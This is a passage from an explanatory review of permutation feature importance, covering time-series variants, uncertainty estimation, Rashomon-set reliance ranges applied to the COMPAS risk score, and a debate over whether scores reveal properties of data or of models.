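Shuffling a step can also lower the error because of its correlation with a neighbouring step. Suppose the outcome equals the 23:00 value, but the model predicts 1.2 times that value plus 0.1 times the 22:00 value. The prediction is too high when the 23:00 heart rate is high, and the 22:00 value usually adds to the error because the two values tend to be high together. Shuffling the 22:00 values breaks this link and lowers the squared error from 0.086 to 0.050.

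*TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on simulated sequences with 24 steps and eight features. The outcome depended on one feature during three steps and on another during three later steps, and values at different steps were independent. Shuffling each feature separately at each step correctly located both periods.

In another simulation, two features were noisy copies of the same signal. Zhao and colleagues replaced each copy with its average, first one at a time and then both together. When the copies had a correlation of 0.98, the two individual scores added up to 50 percent of the effect of replacing both. The individual scores were low because the model could still get the signal from the other copy, and the same cause applies to neighbouring time steps.

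The paper's own method, TempShap, starts with every cell set to its average and restores the cells one by one in random order. Each cell's credit is the drop in error when it is restored, averaged over many orders. The pair's total credit was about 104 percent of its joint effect.

They also tested TempShap on real forecasts by deleting the highest-ranked cells first and measuring how quickly accuracy fell. When averages replaced the deleted cells, TempShap's ranking did better than one-at-a-time scores in 26 of 27 runs. When the replacements were realistic given the remaining cells, it did better in only 11. Which ranking does better therefore depends on what replaces the deleted cells.

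### Replacing a whole window

A simpler remedy is to replace several consecutive hours together. If a patient receives another patient's heart rates for 20:00 to 23:00, those four values still fit one another, and the only unnatural jump is between 19:00 and 20:00. A window in the middle of the record has two such jumps, one at each end. Replacing the whole history leaves no jumps within the series.

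But the wider the window, the less it shows about timing. Sood and Craven (2021), in *Feature Importance Explanations for Temporal Black-Box Models*, therefore search for the shortest window that contains nearly all of a feature's importance. Suppose that replacing all 24 heart rates raises the error by 0.40, and we allow the hours before the window and the hours after it to account for less than 2.5 percent of this each, or 0.01. The search is then:

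1. Replace hours 1 to 12. If the error rises by less than 0.01, try a longer stretch, such as hours 1 to 18. If it rises by more, try a shorter one.
2. Continue until we find the longest early stretch that we can replace with a rise below 0.01.
3. Search in the same way for the longest such stretch at the end.
4. The hours in between are the important window.

Because each try roughly halves the remaining possibilities, finding one boundary among 24 hours takes about five tries.

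Sood and Craven then reorder the values within that window to test whether order matters. If the model used only the average of the last six hours, reordering all 24 would be misleading, because it would move older values into those six hours and raise the error even though the order within them was irrelevant.

*OrdShap* (2025) moves values to different positions in a sequence to separate the effect of a value from the effect of its position.

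In 100 simulations with ten features and 20 time steps, Sood and Craven's method found 92 percent of the relevant steps, and about 5 percent of the steps it selected were irrelevant. Shuffling single steps found 82 percent, and 18 percent of the steps it selected were irrelevant, even though Sood and Craven gave it the correct number of steps to select. It took about four times as long. However, the steps that mattered for each relevant feature formed a single continuous window, as their method assumes. If a model uses this morning's reading and yesterday morning's, the method will return one long window that includes the irrelevant hours between them.

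Sood and Craven also applied the method to an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a neural network that reads a sequence step by step and carries information forward. The network predicted deaths in hospital from 76 features recorded over the first 48 hours in intensive care. The method selected 31 features, and their important time windows were almost always near the end of the 48 hours. For some of these features, the order of the values mattered, which suggests that the network was using trends.

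To check the result, they trained a new network on only these features and windows, with all other hours set to zero. Its AUC was 0.836, compared with 0.838 for the original network. Twenty networks trained on random selections of 31 features and windows had an average AUC of 0.801. The selected windows evidently contained almost all the useful information, though this doesn't show that the original network ignored the rest.

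Zhao and colleagues applied TempShap to three types of model on weather, electricity transformer and exchange-rate data. In most cases, importance was spread almost evenly over the 24 input steps, so recent steps don't always matter most. No type of model consistently relied on more recent steps than the other two did.

Replacing a window of one signal can still create mismatches between signals, such as one patient's racing heart paired with another's resting blood pressure. We can avoid this by swapping in all five signals together, taken from the same patient over the same hours. The score then shows which hours matter but not which signals.

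*Decoding non-invasive brain activity with novel deep-learning approaches* (2025) shuffles parts of brain recordings across trials to find out when and where the recordings contain useful information. Each part is a window of time, an individual sensor, or a block that spans both.

### Keeping the season, the hour and the trend realistic

When the data come from one long series, a replacement value can come from the wrong time of year. *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (2025) criticises a SHAP method that also fills in values from other records, because this can produce unrealistic inputs such as 30°C in winter, high temperatures at night and sudden jumps in electricity demand. Shuffling temperatures across all test observations, as the mortality study did, could create similar records.

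One remedy is to shuffle temperatures only among records from the same month and hour of day, which is a simple form of conditional permutation importance. A July afternoon then receives a value from another July afternoon. This prevents summer heat in January, but unrealistic jumps between neighbouring hours remain. Suppose temperatures have a standard deviation of 8 degrees over the year and 4 degrees within a given month and hour, while real changes from one hour to the next have a standard deviation of 1 degree. Ordinary shuffling creates jumps with a standard deviation of about 11 degrees. Shuffling within month and hour reduces this to about 6, still far above the real 1 degree. Replacing whole days with others from the same month would also keep the changes within each day realistic.

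Matching the month and hour isn't enough if the series has a trend, because a value from another year can be unrealistic even in the right season. Suppose a shop's monthly sales rise steadily from 100 to 200 over ten years, and a model predicts that next month's sales will equal this month's. Shuffling this month's sales across all ten years gives a score of about 1,670 by squared error, while shuffling them only within each year gives about 17. Most of the first score reflects the growth over the decade, which sales from any other recent month would also show.

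Drawing the replacements from the training set, as Norgeot and colleagues did, makes this worse if the training data come from earlier years. If the model was trained on the first eight years, the replacements are on average 50 below the sales of the last two years, and that difference alone adds 2,500 to the squared error. Norgeot and colleagues avoided this problem by dividing their patients at random instead of by date.

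Forecasters can also remove the trend before training, for example by giving the model each month's change from the previous month instead of the level. The scores then measure how much the model relies on past changes.

**Replacing one time step with a predicted value** avoids most jumps in the series without replacing a whole window. Cardenas, Arjona and Delicado (2026) do this for models that forecast a series from its own past, in *Autorelevance function and other feature relevance measures for univariate time series*. They predict one lag using either a linear regression on the other lags or the forecasting model itself, then measure how much the forecast error rises when the prediction replaces the real value.

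One test of the method used 1,000 simulated values, each equal to 0.4 times the previous value minus 0.5 times the value three steps back, plus noise. Lags 1 and 3 had by far the highest scores for both a linear model and an LSTM. In the linear model, lag 2 correctly scored close to zero. But ordinary shuffling would also pass this test if the linear model were exact, because the coefficient of lag 2 would be zero. The test is also easier than one with hourly temperatures, because neighbouring values in this series have a correlation of only about 0.42.

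Cardenas and colleagues applied the method to real data, the monthly number of international airline passengers from 1949 to 1960, with the trend and yearly cycle removed. With a standard statistical model for these data, lags 1, 12 and 13 had the highest scores, as expected. With a neural network, lag 9 also stood out. They warn that a poor forecasting model will also predict the missing lag poorly, so the scores may be misleading.

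Any method that uses realistic replacements also gives higher scores to steps at the start and end of a record. Suppose the correlation is 0.9 between neighbouring hours, 0.81 between hours two apart, and so on. The last hour has only one neighbour, which leaves 19 percent of its variance unexplained. An hour in the middle has two, which leave only 10.5 percent unexplained. Even if a linear model gives all 24 hours the same coefficient, the first and last hours will score almost twice as high as the others. The last hour's high score could easily be mistaken for a sign that the model relies more on recent data.

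### Forecasts for several places and hours

Weather data add another dimension, because each date has readings from many stations. Feik, Lerch and Stühmer (2024), in *Graph Neural Networks and Spatial Information Learning for Post-Processing Ensemble Weather Forecasts*, trained neural networks to correct temperature forecasts for 122 European stations. The inputs were ensemble forecasts, sets of slightly different simulations of the same weather. They shuffled each feature in two stages:

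1. Shuffle the dates, so that each date receives the feature's values from another date.
2. Within each date, shuffle the values among the stations and simulations.

Shuffling only the dates would give a station's altitude a score of zero, because a station has the same altitude every day. Shuffling only within each date would also give the day of the year a score of zero, because all stations share it. The two-stage shuffle can give both a nonzero score. It also ensures that each station's identifier still appears equally often on every date, which a single shuffle of all values would not. But it doesn't keep the values realistic, since a summer temperature from a low-lying station can be assigned to a much higher station in winter.

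Feik and colleagues repeated the procedure with ten trained networks. The three most important features were the forecast temperature and its recent maximum and minimum, which together accounted for about 62 percent of the total importance. Their individual shares changed substantially between forecasts for one, three and five days ahead, but their combined share stayed within about one percentage point. We would expect this if the networks could use the three interchangeably, so the combined score is more informative than the ranking within the group.

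A feature's importance can also depend on which hour the model predicts. Schulz and Lerch trained a separate wind-gust model for each forecast hour, so they could plot each feature's score over the day. Ground temperature mattered mainly in the first few hours, which fell in the early morning. Solar radiation became relevant around the evening, when the air near the ground cools and the wind often drops. These scores show which forecasts a feature helps with, whereas a heat map of input steps shows which past values the model uses. For a model that predicts many hours at once, we can combine the two by computing the change in error separately for each predicted hour.

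### Measuring sensitivity with gradients

Gradients can also measure the influence of each lag in a neural network, without replacing any values. A gradient describes how much the prediction changes when an input changes very slightly. In *Sensitivity based Neural Networks Explanations*, Horel, Mison and colleagues (2018) square the gradient for each feature at a given lag, average the squares over all sequences and take the square root. They then average over the features and scale the results so that all lags add up to 100.

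This creates no unrealistic records, and autocorrelation doesn't directly affect the result. In the heart-rate example, both hours would get a score of 50 in either model. But the method doesn't use the outcome, so a lag can score highly even if it makes the predictions worse. It can also miss large effects. If a model raises an alarm whenever the heart rate exceeds 120, a tiny change in heart rate almost never affects the prediction, so the gradient is nearly always zero, even though shuffling the heart rates would change many of the alarms. Horel and colleagues tested only their scores for whole features, on data without time steps, so their paper doesn't show how well the lag scores work.

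*A Multi-Timestep LSTM Ensemble regressor for Enhanced Short-Term Runoff Prediction* (2026) ranks the inputs of a river runoff model by permutation importance, by gradients and by the weights inside the LSTM, then gives each input an overall rank. Agreement between the three rankings is reassuring, but the overall rank can hide disagreements. Only permutation importance measures how much the model's accuracy depends on each input.

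## How much does the score depend on chance and on which good model was trained?

An importance score can change if we shuffle the feature again, test the model on other records or train the model again. Most software repeats only the shuffling, so its error bars can be much too narrow.

Suppose the outcome is x plus noise, each with a variance of 1. An analyst trains a linear model on 100 records, tests it on another 100 and averages 30 shuffles. By squared error, the score should be 2. If only one source of chance varies at a time, the score has these standard deviations:

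| What varies | Standard deviation | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| The 30 shuffles | 0.05 | More shuffles |
| The 100 validation records | 0.35 | More validation records |
| The 100 training records | 0.20 | More training records |

The combined standard deviation is about 0.4, eight times that from shuffling alone. Using 3,000 shuffles would reduce the standard deviation from shuffling to 0.005 but hardly change the total.

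Many training methods also involve chance, such as a neural network's random starting weights, so the same training records can produce different models.

Which of these sources matter depends on the question, and *xplainfi* distinguishes three questions. The first is how much one fitted model relies on a feature. The model is already trained, so only the shuffles and the validation records add uncertainty, which we can estimate from the individual losses on one test set. The second is how much models from a given training method tend to rely on the feature, and answering it requires retraining. The third is how much the best possible predictor relies on it. Analysts have to approximate that predictor with the strongest model they can build.

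### Retraining on resampled data

We can cover all three sources of variation by training a model on a random two thirds of the records, computing the scores on the remaining third, and repeating this with, say, 15 random splits. Each repeat changes the training records, the validation records and the shuffles.

An ordinary t-test on these scores is unsafe because it treats them as independent. Any two of the training sets share about two thirds of their records, so an unusual record affects many of the scores in the same way. The test's standard error is s/√J, where s is the standard deviation of the scores and J is the number of splits. With 1,000 splits it would be close to zero, even though the analyst had collected no new data.

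*xplainfi* offers a correction that Nadeau and Bengio published in 2003:

corrected standard error = s × √(1/J + test records / training records).

With 15 splits and a third of the records held out, this is about 2.9 times the ordinary standard error. It can't fall below 0.7 × s, however many splits we add.

The package also computes uncorrected intervals for comparison, but its paper describes them as invalid for inference. Even the corrected intervals don't contain the true value as often as they should, and they assume the scores are normally distributed. The package warns users who run fewer than 10 splits. Its paper cites one recommendation of 10 to 15 splits and another of 25 splits with 90 percent of the records used for training.

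A valid confidence interval can exclude zero even for an input that adds no information. The paper applies the correction to the artificial data described earlier, in which x₂ is correlated with x₁ but has no effect of its own. With a gradient boosting model and R² as the metric, x₁ scored 1.62 and x₂ only 0.0011, but the 95 percent interval for x₂ ran from 0.0005 to 0.0017, and its p-value was 0.004. The models presumably made slight use of x₂ as a stand-in for x₁, as in the false positives that Chamma and colleagues found, so the average score for x₂ could really be above zero.

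A significance test on a single test set can also mislead because it accounts only for chance in the validation records. The same paper computes removal importance with random forests, and the feature x₄, which is pure noise, has a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻³³ even after an adjustment for testing four features. This shows that the forests with and without x₄ differ in accuracy, but that can happen because of chance in training or because removing any column changes how a forest chooses its splits.

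Testing more features creates more false alarms. *xplainfi* can adjust the p-values to limit either the chance of any false alarm or the expected share of false alarms among the selected features. Limiting the share is often enough for exploration, while limiting the chance of any false alarm suits a study that has to confirm a result. Most of these adjustments leave the confidence intervals unchanged, so an interval can exclude zero even when the adjusted p-value is not significant.

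### Many shuffles of a small dataset

The remote-sensing study examined which of 14 features explained the reported accuracy of models that classify satellite and aerial images. Each of its 86 records was a trial of one such model. Only one feature, the share of a trial's data in the most common class, had at least 97.5 percent of its 1,000 error ratios above 1.

The result makes sense, because a model that always guesses a class containing 90 percent of the records is right 90 percent of the time. But the criterion applies to single shuffles, so it doesn't measure how uncertain the average is. If a feature's ratios averaged 1.05 with a standard deviation of 0.04, about a tenth of them would be below 1, so the feature would fail the criterion however precisely we knew its average.

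The 1,000 ratios also aren't 1,000 independent observations, because the 86 trials came from only 20 studies, and one study supplied 27 of them. *Performance of models for monitoring sustainable development goals from remote sensing* therefore repeated its main regression analysis without that study. The share of the most common class was still the only feature selected under one criterion, though image resolution was also selected under a more lenient one. Repeating the analysis this way tests whether the conclusion depends on a single study, which extra shuffles can't do.

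### What would a useless feature score?

Another way to judge a score is to compare it with the scores of features known to be useless. The simplest method is to add a column of random numbers before training. Cardot, Tichenor and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning to Predict Spectral Anisotropy in Valence-to-Core X-ray Emission Spectroscopy*, did this with a random forest that predicts how strongly a compound's X-ray emission depends on direction, using data on about 11,500 crystal structures. They divided every feature's score by the noise column's score, so a result of 1 means the feature did no better than noise.

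Dividing by a noise column's score can be unstable, because on new records that score is zero on average and in any one run is a small number that could be negative. If it rose from 0.0001 in one run to 0.0004 in the next while the other features' scores stayed the same, their normalised scores would fall to a quarter of their previous values. It is safer to add many noise columns and check how many of them outscore the real feature.

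The noise column also doesn't help rank similar features. The two leading features in the X-ray study describe how unevenly the neighbouring atoms are arranged, and differ only in whether they include the atoms' charges. Cardot and colleagues suggest that the version without charges scored slightly higher because the charges are uncertain estimates. But forests can divide importance between near-copies in many ways, so the researchers would need to retrain the forest several times to see whether the order is stable.

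André Altmann and colleagues (a different Altmann from the one cited in earlier sections) proposed **shuffling the outcomes** in 2010:

1. Train a model and compute every feature's importance.
2. Shuffle the outcome column, so that no feature has any relation to it.
3. Train a new model on these records and compute the importances again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, perhaps 100 times. This gives each feature its own null distribution, the scores it gets when there is nothing to find.
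5. The p-value is the share of these scores that are at least as high as the real one.

This accounts for each feature's own properties, such as its number of distinct values, which can affect how a forest uses it. But it requires training 100 extra models, and 100 null scores can't establish a p-value much below 0.01. Altmann and colleagues therefore also fit a smooth distribution to the null scores to estimate smaller p-values.

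Janitza and colleagues later proposed a faster method for random forests that estimates the null distribution from the negative scores. If useless features are equally likely to score above or below zero by chance, the negative scores give half of the distribution, and mirroring them around zero gives the other half. Suppose 480 of 1,000 genes have negative scores. Mirroring gives 960 null values, and if 12 of them are above 0.02, a gene with a score of 0.02 has a p-value of 12/960, or about 0.013.

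This method doesn't require shuffling the outcomes, but it requires many useless features. With ten features, of which three score below zero, the null distribution would have only six values. The scores of useless features must also be symmetric around zero. Ordinary out-of-bag scores are skewed, so Janitza and colleagues compute them on data that the forest didn't use for training.

All these baselines can miss features that score well only because they stand in for useful ones. A random column isn't correlated with any useful feature, and shuffling the outcomes leaves no useful features to stand in for. Nicodemus and colleagues found that correlated features lost almost all their advantage when no feature affected the outcome, as is the case after shuffling. A feature that doesn't affect the outcome but is correlated with one that does can therefore score far above its null distribution.

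### Averaging models or averaging scores

An analyst with ten trained models can average their ten scores for each feature, or average the models' predictions and score the combined model. Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026) argue for the second option in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*.

An estimated error can be wrong because the number of test records is limited. It can also be wrong because the model is worse than the best possible predictor. The type of model may be unable to represent the true relation, the training data are limited, and training involves chance. Averaging the scores of several models makes the result less random, but each score still comes from an imperfect model. Averaging their predictions instead produces a better model. With squared error, the combined model's error is never higher than the average error of its members.

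This matters most for removal importance, which subtracts the error of one trained model from that of another. Each model has its own excess error, and the two don't generally cancel. Apart from chance in the test set, Paillard and colleagues find that combining B models multiplies the mistake in the score by

ρ + (1 − ρ)/B,

where ρ is the correlation between the models' predictions. For ten models with a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 0.55, so the mistake is almost halved. If the models are nearly identical, combining them achieves almost nothing.

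Permutation importance benefits much less from averaging models because it uses the same model before and after shuffling, so much of the model's excess error cancels out. For example, suppose the outcome is x plus noise, and x has a variance of 1. The importance score of x is 1.6 under the model 0.8x and 2.4 under the model 1.2x. The average of these scores is 2, the same as the score under the averaged model, x.

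For permutation importance, the argument depends on **support positivity**, the assumption that every combination of feature values occurs with at least some minimum density. Without it, a model could be accurate on real records and badly wrong on shuffled ones, and the errors would no longer cancel. Paillard and colleagues call this a strong assumption because it limits how dependent the features can be. It fails when some combinations are impossible, such as pregnant men. Strictly speaking, it also fails for the correlated pair in Hooker and Mentch's ten-feature test, because the density of those records falls to zero in two of the corners.

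When the assumption fails, the two kinds of averaging can give very different answers. Suppose again that x₂ is an exact copy of x₁, and we have two perfect models, 2x₁ and 2x₂. The score for x₁ is 8 in the first model and 0 in the second, so their average reliance on it is 4. Averaging the models' predictions gives the combined model x₁ + x₂, in which the score for x₁ is 2.

Paillard and colleagues tested both options on three simulated problems with 20 features and 512 records, using neural networks and random forests and repeating each test 100 times. They measured how close the scores came to those from a very large sample, and how well the scores separated relevant features from irrelevant ones. For removal importance, the combined models did better on both measures. For permutation importance, the combined models predicted much more accurately than their members, but the scores barely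 improved. The correlations between features were at most 0.3, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when features are near-copies of each other.

They also predicted the body mass index of 46,382 people in the UK Biobank from proteins in their blood. A combination of ten models explained 62 percent of the variance, compared with an average of 54 percent for the single models. Two proteins with known links to insulin and fat mass stood out in the combined model's removal scores. When the researchers averaged the single models' scores instead, the error bars for these proteins largely overlapped with zero.

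Combining models makes sense if the combined model is the one in use or if the aim is to learn about the data. But if a hospital uses only one of the ten models, an auditor needs that model's score.

### All the models that predict about equally well

Retraining shows how much the models from one training method differ. Another analyst might use a different method and get an equally accurate model that relies on other features. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four witnesses describe the same event differently.

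Fisher and colleagues therefore study every model in a chosen class, such as all linear models with certain features, that predicts nearly as well as a reference model. With E₀ for a model's expected loss, the **Rashomon set** contains every model f in the class for which

E₀(f) ≤ E₀(reference model) + ε,

where ε is the extra error that the analyst is willing to accept. **Model class reliance** is the range from the lowest to the highest permutation importance in this set, measured as a ratio.

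The running example shows how wide this range can be. The outcome is x₁ + x₂ plus noise with a variance of 1, the class contains all linear models with these two features, and the reference model has the exact coefficients. If we accept up to 10 percent more error than the reference model has, the ranges are:

| Shuffled | Correlation of x₁ and x₂ | Ratio for the exact model | Range in the Rashomon set |
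|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | 3 | 2.2 to 3.4 |
| x₁ | 0.9 | 3 | 1.2 to 6.1 |
| x₁ and x₂ together | 0.9 | 8.6 | 6.8 to 9.1 |

At a correlation of 0.9, the model 0.29x₁ + 1.71x₂ is at the low end of the range for x₁, and 1.71x₁ + 0.29x₂ is at the high end. Both are almost as accurate as the exact model. Every good model relies on the pair, but good models can divide the weight between the two inputs very differently.

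If the upper end of a range is close to 1, no good model in the class relies much on the feature, so we can drop it without losing much accuracy. If the lower end is well above 1, every good model in the class relies substantially on the feature. A wide range means that good models can differ greatly in how much they rely on it. The range covers every model in the class that is accurate enough, however it was trained. A broader class or a larger ε can widen the range but can't narrow it.

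In the example, the range would be just as wide with unlimited data, so it isn't a confidence interval. To account for limited data as well, Fisher and colleagues use a bootstrap, repeatedly drawing new samples from the validation records and recomputing the range. The final interval runs from the 2.5th percentile of the lower ends to the 97.5th percentile of the upper ends.

Simulations tested estimates of how much the true relation relies on each feature when that relation was curved but the class contained only straight-line models. With moderate curvature, the method's intervals still covered the true value at least 95 percent of the time, while an ordinary bootstrap that retrained a single model each time began to fail. The method's intervals were about two to four times as wide as the bootstrap's. With stronger curvature, both methods failed, and more data generally made this worse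 because the intervals narrowed around the wrong value.

Finding the ends of the range is also hard because it means searching the whole class for the models with the highest and lowest reliance. Fisher and colleagues give procedures for linear models and for kernel models, which predict from a record's similarity to a set of reference records. They leave the problem open for neural networks.

### Race and sex in the COMPAS score

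Fisher and colleagues used model class reliance to study COMPAS, whose formula is a trade secret. Their data described 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida, all recorded as African-American or Caucasian. They predicted each defendant's COMPAS score for violent reoffending, rather than reoffending itself, because they wanted to learn about COMPAS.

They used 500 defendants to choose a class of flexible kernel models and train a reference model, and the other 2,873 to measure reliance. They set ε to 10 percent of the cross-validated error. They shuffled race and sex together as one group, and age, number of prior offences and whether the current charge was a felony as another. By squared error, the ratios were:

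| Features shuffled together | Reference model | Model class reliance | 95 percent bootstrap interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.00 to 1.73 |
| Age, prior offences and felony charge | 2.78 | 1.77 to 3.61 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

Some models could therefore imitate COMPAS well without using race or sex. Shuffling the two raised the error by at most 56 percent in any good model in the class. Every good model relied more than that on the other three features, although the bootstrap intervals for the two groups of features overlap slightly. Fisher and colleagues conclude that race and sex play somewhere between no role and a modest one in the COMPAS score. Because they shuffled race and sex together, the result doesn't give a separate range for race.

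To apply these ranges to COMPAS itself, we need to assume that the class contains at least one accurate model that relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS relies on them or on proxies missing from the data. COMPAS doesn't have to belong to the class. That assumption is weaker than assuming we know the form of its formula, but nobody can check it without access to COMPAS. If COMPAS used a proxy for race in a way that no accurate model in the class could match, its reliance could lie outside the range.

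The upper limit of 3.61 for the other three features depends on the choice of model class. Because the researchers limited the models' flexibility, 3.61 is the highest ratio that any model in the class can reach, whether or not it is accurate. COMPAS could rely on those features even more.

The low range for race and sex also doesn't rule out that race influences the predictions indirectly through the other features. If the police arrest one racial group more often for the same behaviour, the number of prior offences partly reflects race. Shuffling the race column leaves the prior offences unchanged, so the model still receives any information about race that they carry.

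## Does the score reveal anything about the data, or only about the model?

Suppose a river's level depends on rainfall in the hills, x₁, and equals x₁ plus noise. A gauge in the valley records almost the same rainfall, x₂. Both variables have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.99. Training happened to produce a model that ignores x₁ and predicts 0.99x₂. Measured by squared error, the permutation importance is 1.96 for x₂ and 0 for x₁.

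Someone auditing the flood-warning system can use these scores as they are. If the valley gauge jams, the forecasts fail even if the hill gauge still works, because the model doesn't use the hill gauge. So it doesn't matter to the auditor that the valley gauge is redundant. Similarly, Fisher and colleagues wanted to know whether COMPAS relied on proxies for race and sex as well as on race and sex themselves.

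The same scores would mislead a hydrologist who wants to know what drives the river. Valley rainfall is a null feature, because it adds no information about the river once we know the hill rainfall. Its conditional score is zero, and a model retrained without it would use the hill gauge and predict slightly better.

Many scientists train models for the hydrologist's purpose, and researchers disagree about what the ordinary score can tell them.

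### The case for reading it as plain association

Ewald and colleagues distinguish between a feature that is associated with the outcome by itself and one that adds information once all the others are known. Valley rainfall is associated with the river's level but adds no information once the other features are known. In the earlier example with two coin tosses, where the outcome is whether the coins differ, each coin adds information but is not associated with the outcome by itself.

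Because a feature can have one of these properties without the other, they argue that no single score can reveal both. They link ordinary permutation importance to association, since shuffling breaks a feature's relationship with all the other features. *Leave One Feature Out (LOFO) Importance*, a chapter from Molnar's textbook, similarly distinguishes removal importance, which it describes as measuring only a feature's additional predictive value, from "marginal" permutation importance.

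Even to show that a feature is associated with the outcome, the ordinary score needs strong assumptions. According to MCML (2025), a summary from the Munich Center for Machine Learning, where several of the researchers work, the score sometimes highlights features that are correlated only with other features. Ewald and colleagues prove that a nonzero score implies an association with the outcome if the feature is independent of all the other features among records with the same outcome.

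That condition often fails even when the features are independent. Suppose floor area and garden size are unrelated, and both raise a home's price. Among homes that sold for the same price, those with more floor area tend to have smaller gardens, so the two features are dependent given the price.

Ewald and colleagues also show what can go wrong without the condition. Suppose x₁ and the outcome are independent, each with variance 1, and x₂ is an exact copy of x₁. The model x₁ − x₂ predicts 0 for every real record, which is the best possible prediction, and its squared error is 1. Shuffling x₁ raises the error to 3, so x₁ scores 2 although it is independent of the outcome.

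A score of zero rules out an association only under stricter conditions. The feature must be independent of the others, both overall and among records with the same outcome. The model must also be the best possible one under cross-entropy, a loss that scores the whole predicted probability distribution. Squared error isn't enough, as the earlier example of rain and bus journeys showed.

### The reply: the best predictor ignores null features

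Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*. They prove that, for the best possible predictor, a feature's ordinary score is zero exactly when the feature adds no information beyond the others.

They assume additive noise. The outcome is m(x) plus noise, where m(x) is the average outcome for records with features x, and the noise is independent of the features. The features can therefore change the average outcome but not how widely outcomes spread around it. For squared error, the proof runs as follows:

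1. The best predictor is m. Its score for a feature is the average squared difference between its predictions before and after shuffling.
2. An average of squares is zero only if all the squares are zero. A score of zero therefore means that shuffling never changes a prediction.
3. So m doesn't depend on the feature.
4. The noise is independent of the features, so they can affect the outcome only through m. The feature therefore adds no information.

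Conversely, if a feature adds no information, m doesn't depend on it and the score is zero. The proof extends to other strictly convex losses. For yes-or-no outcomes, instead of additive noise, the proof requires that the probability of a yes be a one-to-one function of m, as in logistic regression.

The paper gives counterexamples in both directions to the idea that the score measures a feature's association with the outcome. The river example illustrates one of them. The best predictor uses only the hill gauge, so the valley gauge scores zero despite its strong association with the river's level.

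The other counterexample has the same structure as the two coin tosses. The feature by itself has no association with the outcome, but its score is positive because the best predictor uses it together with another feature.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues also show that the special conditions under which Ewald and colleagues can rule out an association are strong enough for the same score to rule out added information too.

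The two papers mostly concern different models. Ewald and colleagues ask what follows from the score of whatever model the analyst has, including x₁ − x₂. Reyero Lobo and colleagues treat the trained model as an estimate of the best predictor and ask what that predictor's score would be. In the river example, their theorem describes the model x₁, but the flood-warning system uses 0.99x₂.

The theorem also concerns only whether a score is zero. In the running example with a correlation of 0.9, x₁ and x₂ each score 2 even though each adds only 0.19, because most of each score comes from the other terms in Bénard and colleagues' decomposition. So even the best predictor's scores don't rank features by how much information they add.

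### How well does training filter out null features?

To apply the theorem to trained models, Reyero Lobo and colleagues must also assume what they call asymptotic relevance. Under this assumption, replacing a null feature's values changes the model's predictions by an average amount that approaches zero as the number of training records grows.

Their argument is that using a null feature reduces accuracy. Take the earlier model 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂, where the outcome depends only on x₁ and the two features have a correlation of 0.9. Its squared error is 0.002 above the minimum. Averaging its predictions over the realistic values of x₂ for each x₁ gives the model 0.99x₁, whose error is only 0.0001 above the minimum. With a strictly convex loss, such averaging improves any model that uses a null feature. A training method that reaches the lowest possible error must therefore stop using such features.

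But the incentive is weak when features are strongly correlated, because training depends on errors on real records, and using a close copy adds almost nothing to those errors. In this example, using x₂ raises the model's error on real records by 0.002, while the permutation score of x₂ is 0.018, nine times as much. In the river example, choosing the wrong gauge raises the error by 0.02, and that gauge's score is 1.96.

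Ewald and colleagues simulated 10,000 records with five features, including x₁ and x₂, a copy of x₁ with a little added noise (standard deviation 0.001). Neither affected the outcome. A linear model with interactions, trained on 7,000 of the records, predicted the rest very accurately (R² = 0.9966) but included the term 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂. The two parts cancel out in the original records, but not after one of the features is shuffled. By the covariance formula, this term alone gives each feature a score of about 0.26, compared with a baseline error of 0.01.

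Reyero Lobo and colleagues reply that this is a problem of estimation, since the score of the best predictor would still be zero. They add that the example violates their assumption that no feature is an exact function of the others, but strictly it doesn't, because the copy contains a little noise. With enough data, the coefficients would approach zero. But by the usual formula for regression errors, coefficients of about 1.2 in either direction would be typical with 7,000 records, and reducing them to about 0.01 would take roughly 100 million.

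A further difficulty arises when some combinations of values are impossible, as with the sine and cosine of a random angle. Neither is an exact function of the other, since each sine can go with two different cosines. But their squares always add up to 1, so a model could include the term sine² + cosine² − 1 without changing its prediction for any real record. After shuffling, the term is no longer zero, and both features get a positive score even if they have nothing to do with the outcome. The best predictor is therefore not unique, and no number of real records can settle which version is right. The theorem assumes the version that ignores null features. Many training methods favour simpler models and may find that version, but this depends on the method.

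### Tests on real models

Reyero Lobo and colleagues tested the filtering in eight simulated settings with 2 to 100 features. Seven of these used correlations of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 between features, and the eighth had independent features. The models included linear regression, random forests, gradient boosting, neural networks and a "super learner" that combines many models. They also included TabICL, a recent neural network for tables that predicts from example records given as input, but it required too much computation to use in the settings with 100 features.

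Null features generally had negligible scores. In some settings with strong correlations, they had small positive scores for neural networks and k-nearest neighbours, but these were still far below the scores of the relevant features.

These results support the idea that training filters out most null features at ordinary levels of correlation, but the plotted scores are averages over all the null features in a setting, which could hide a high score for one of them. In the nonlinear setting with 100 features, 93 were null. If one of them scored 0.9 and the rest zero, the average would be about 0.01. None of the settings had correlations above 0.9 by design, so they don't test near-copies like the one in the simulation by Ewald and colleagues.

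The two groups also disagree about a real dataset of daily bicycle rentals. Ewald and colleagues trained a random forest on 731 days and got different rankings from permutation and removal importance. They concluded that the features with the highest permutation scores tend to share information with other features, or may not be associated with rentals at all. Reyero Lobo and colleagues see evidence of filtering, because the year scored about zero in their own models even though a model given only the year could predict rentals to some extent.

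Reyero Lobo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether the year really adds nothing, so they added an artificial null feature that had a correlation of 0.9 with a combination of the real ones. Its permutation score was about zero. Its removal importance should have been zero too, but it varied a lot and was often nonzero.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues say they know of no fully valid test for whether an ordinary permutation score is zero. A t-test is unreliable here because it relies on a normal approximation that fails when the true score is zero.

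Conditional and removal importance have valid tests, some of which work with a limited number of records. These tests are better for finding out whether a feature adds information. To check for a simple association, Ewald and colleagues suggest testing independence directly, or training a model on that feature alone and comparing it with a constant prediction. In their simulation, single-feature models detected all three features associated with the outcome. Ordinary permutation importance missed one of them, apparently because the model relied on a near-copy of it instead.

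### Would changing the input change the outcome?

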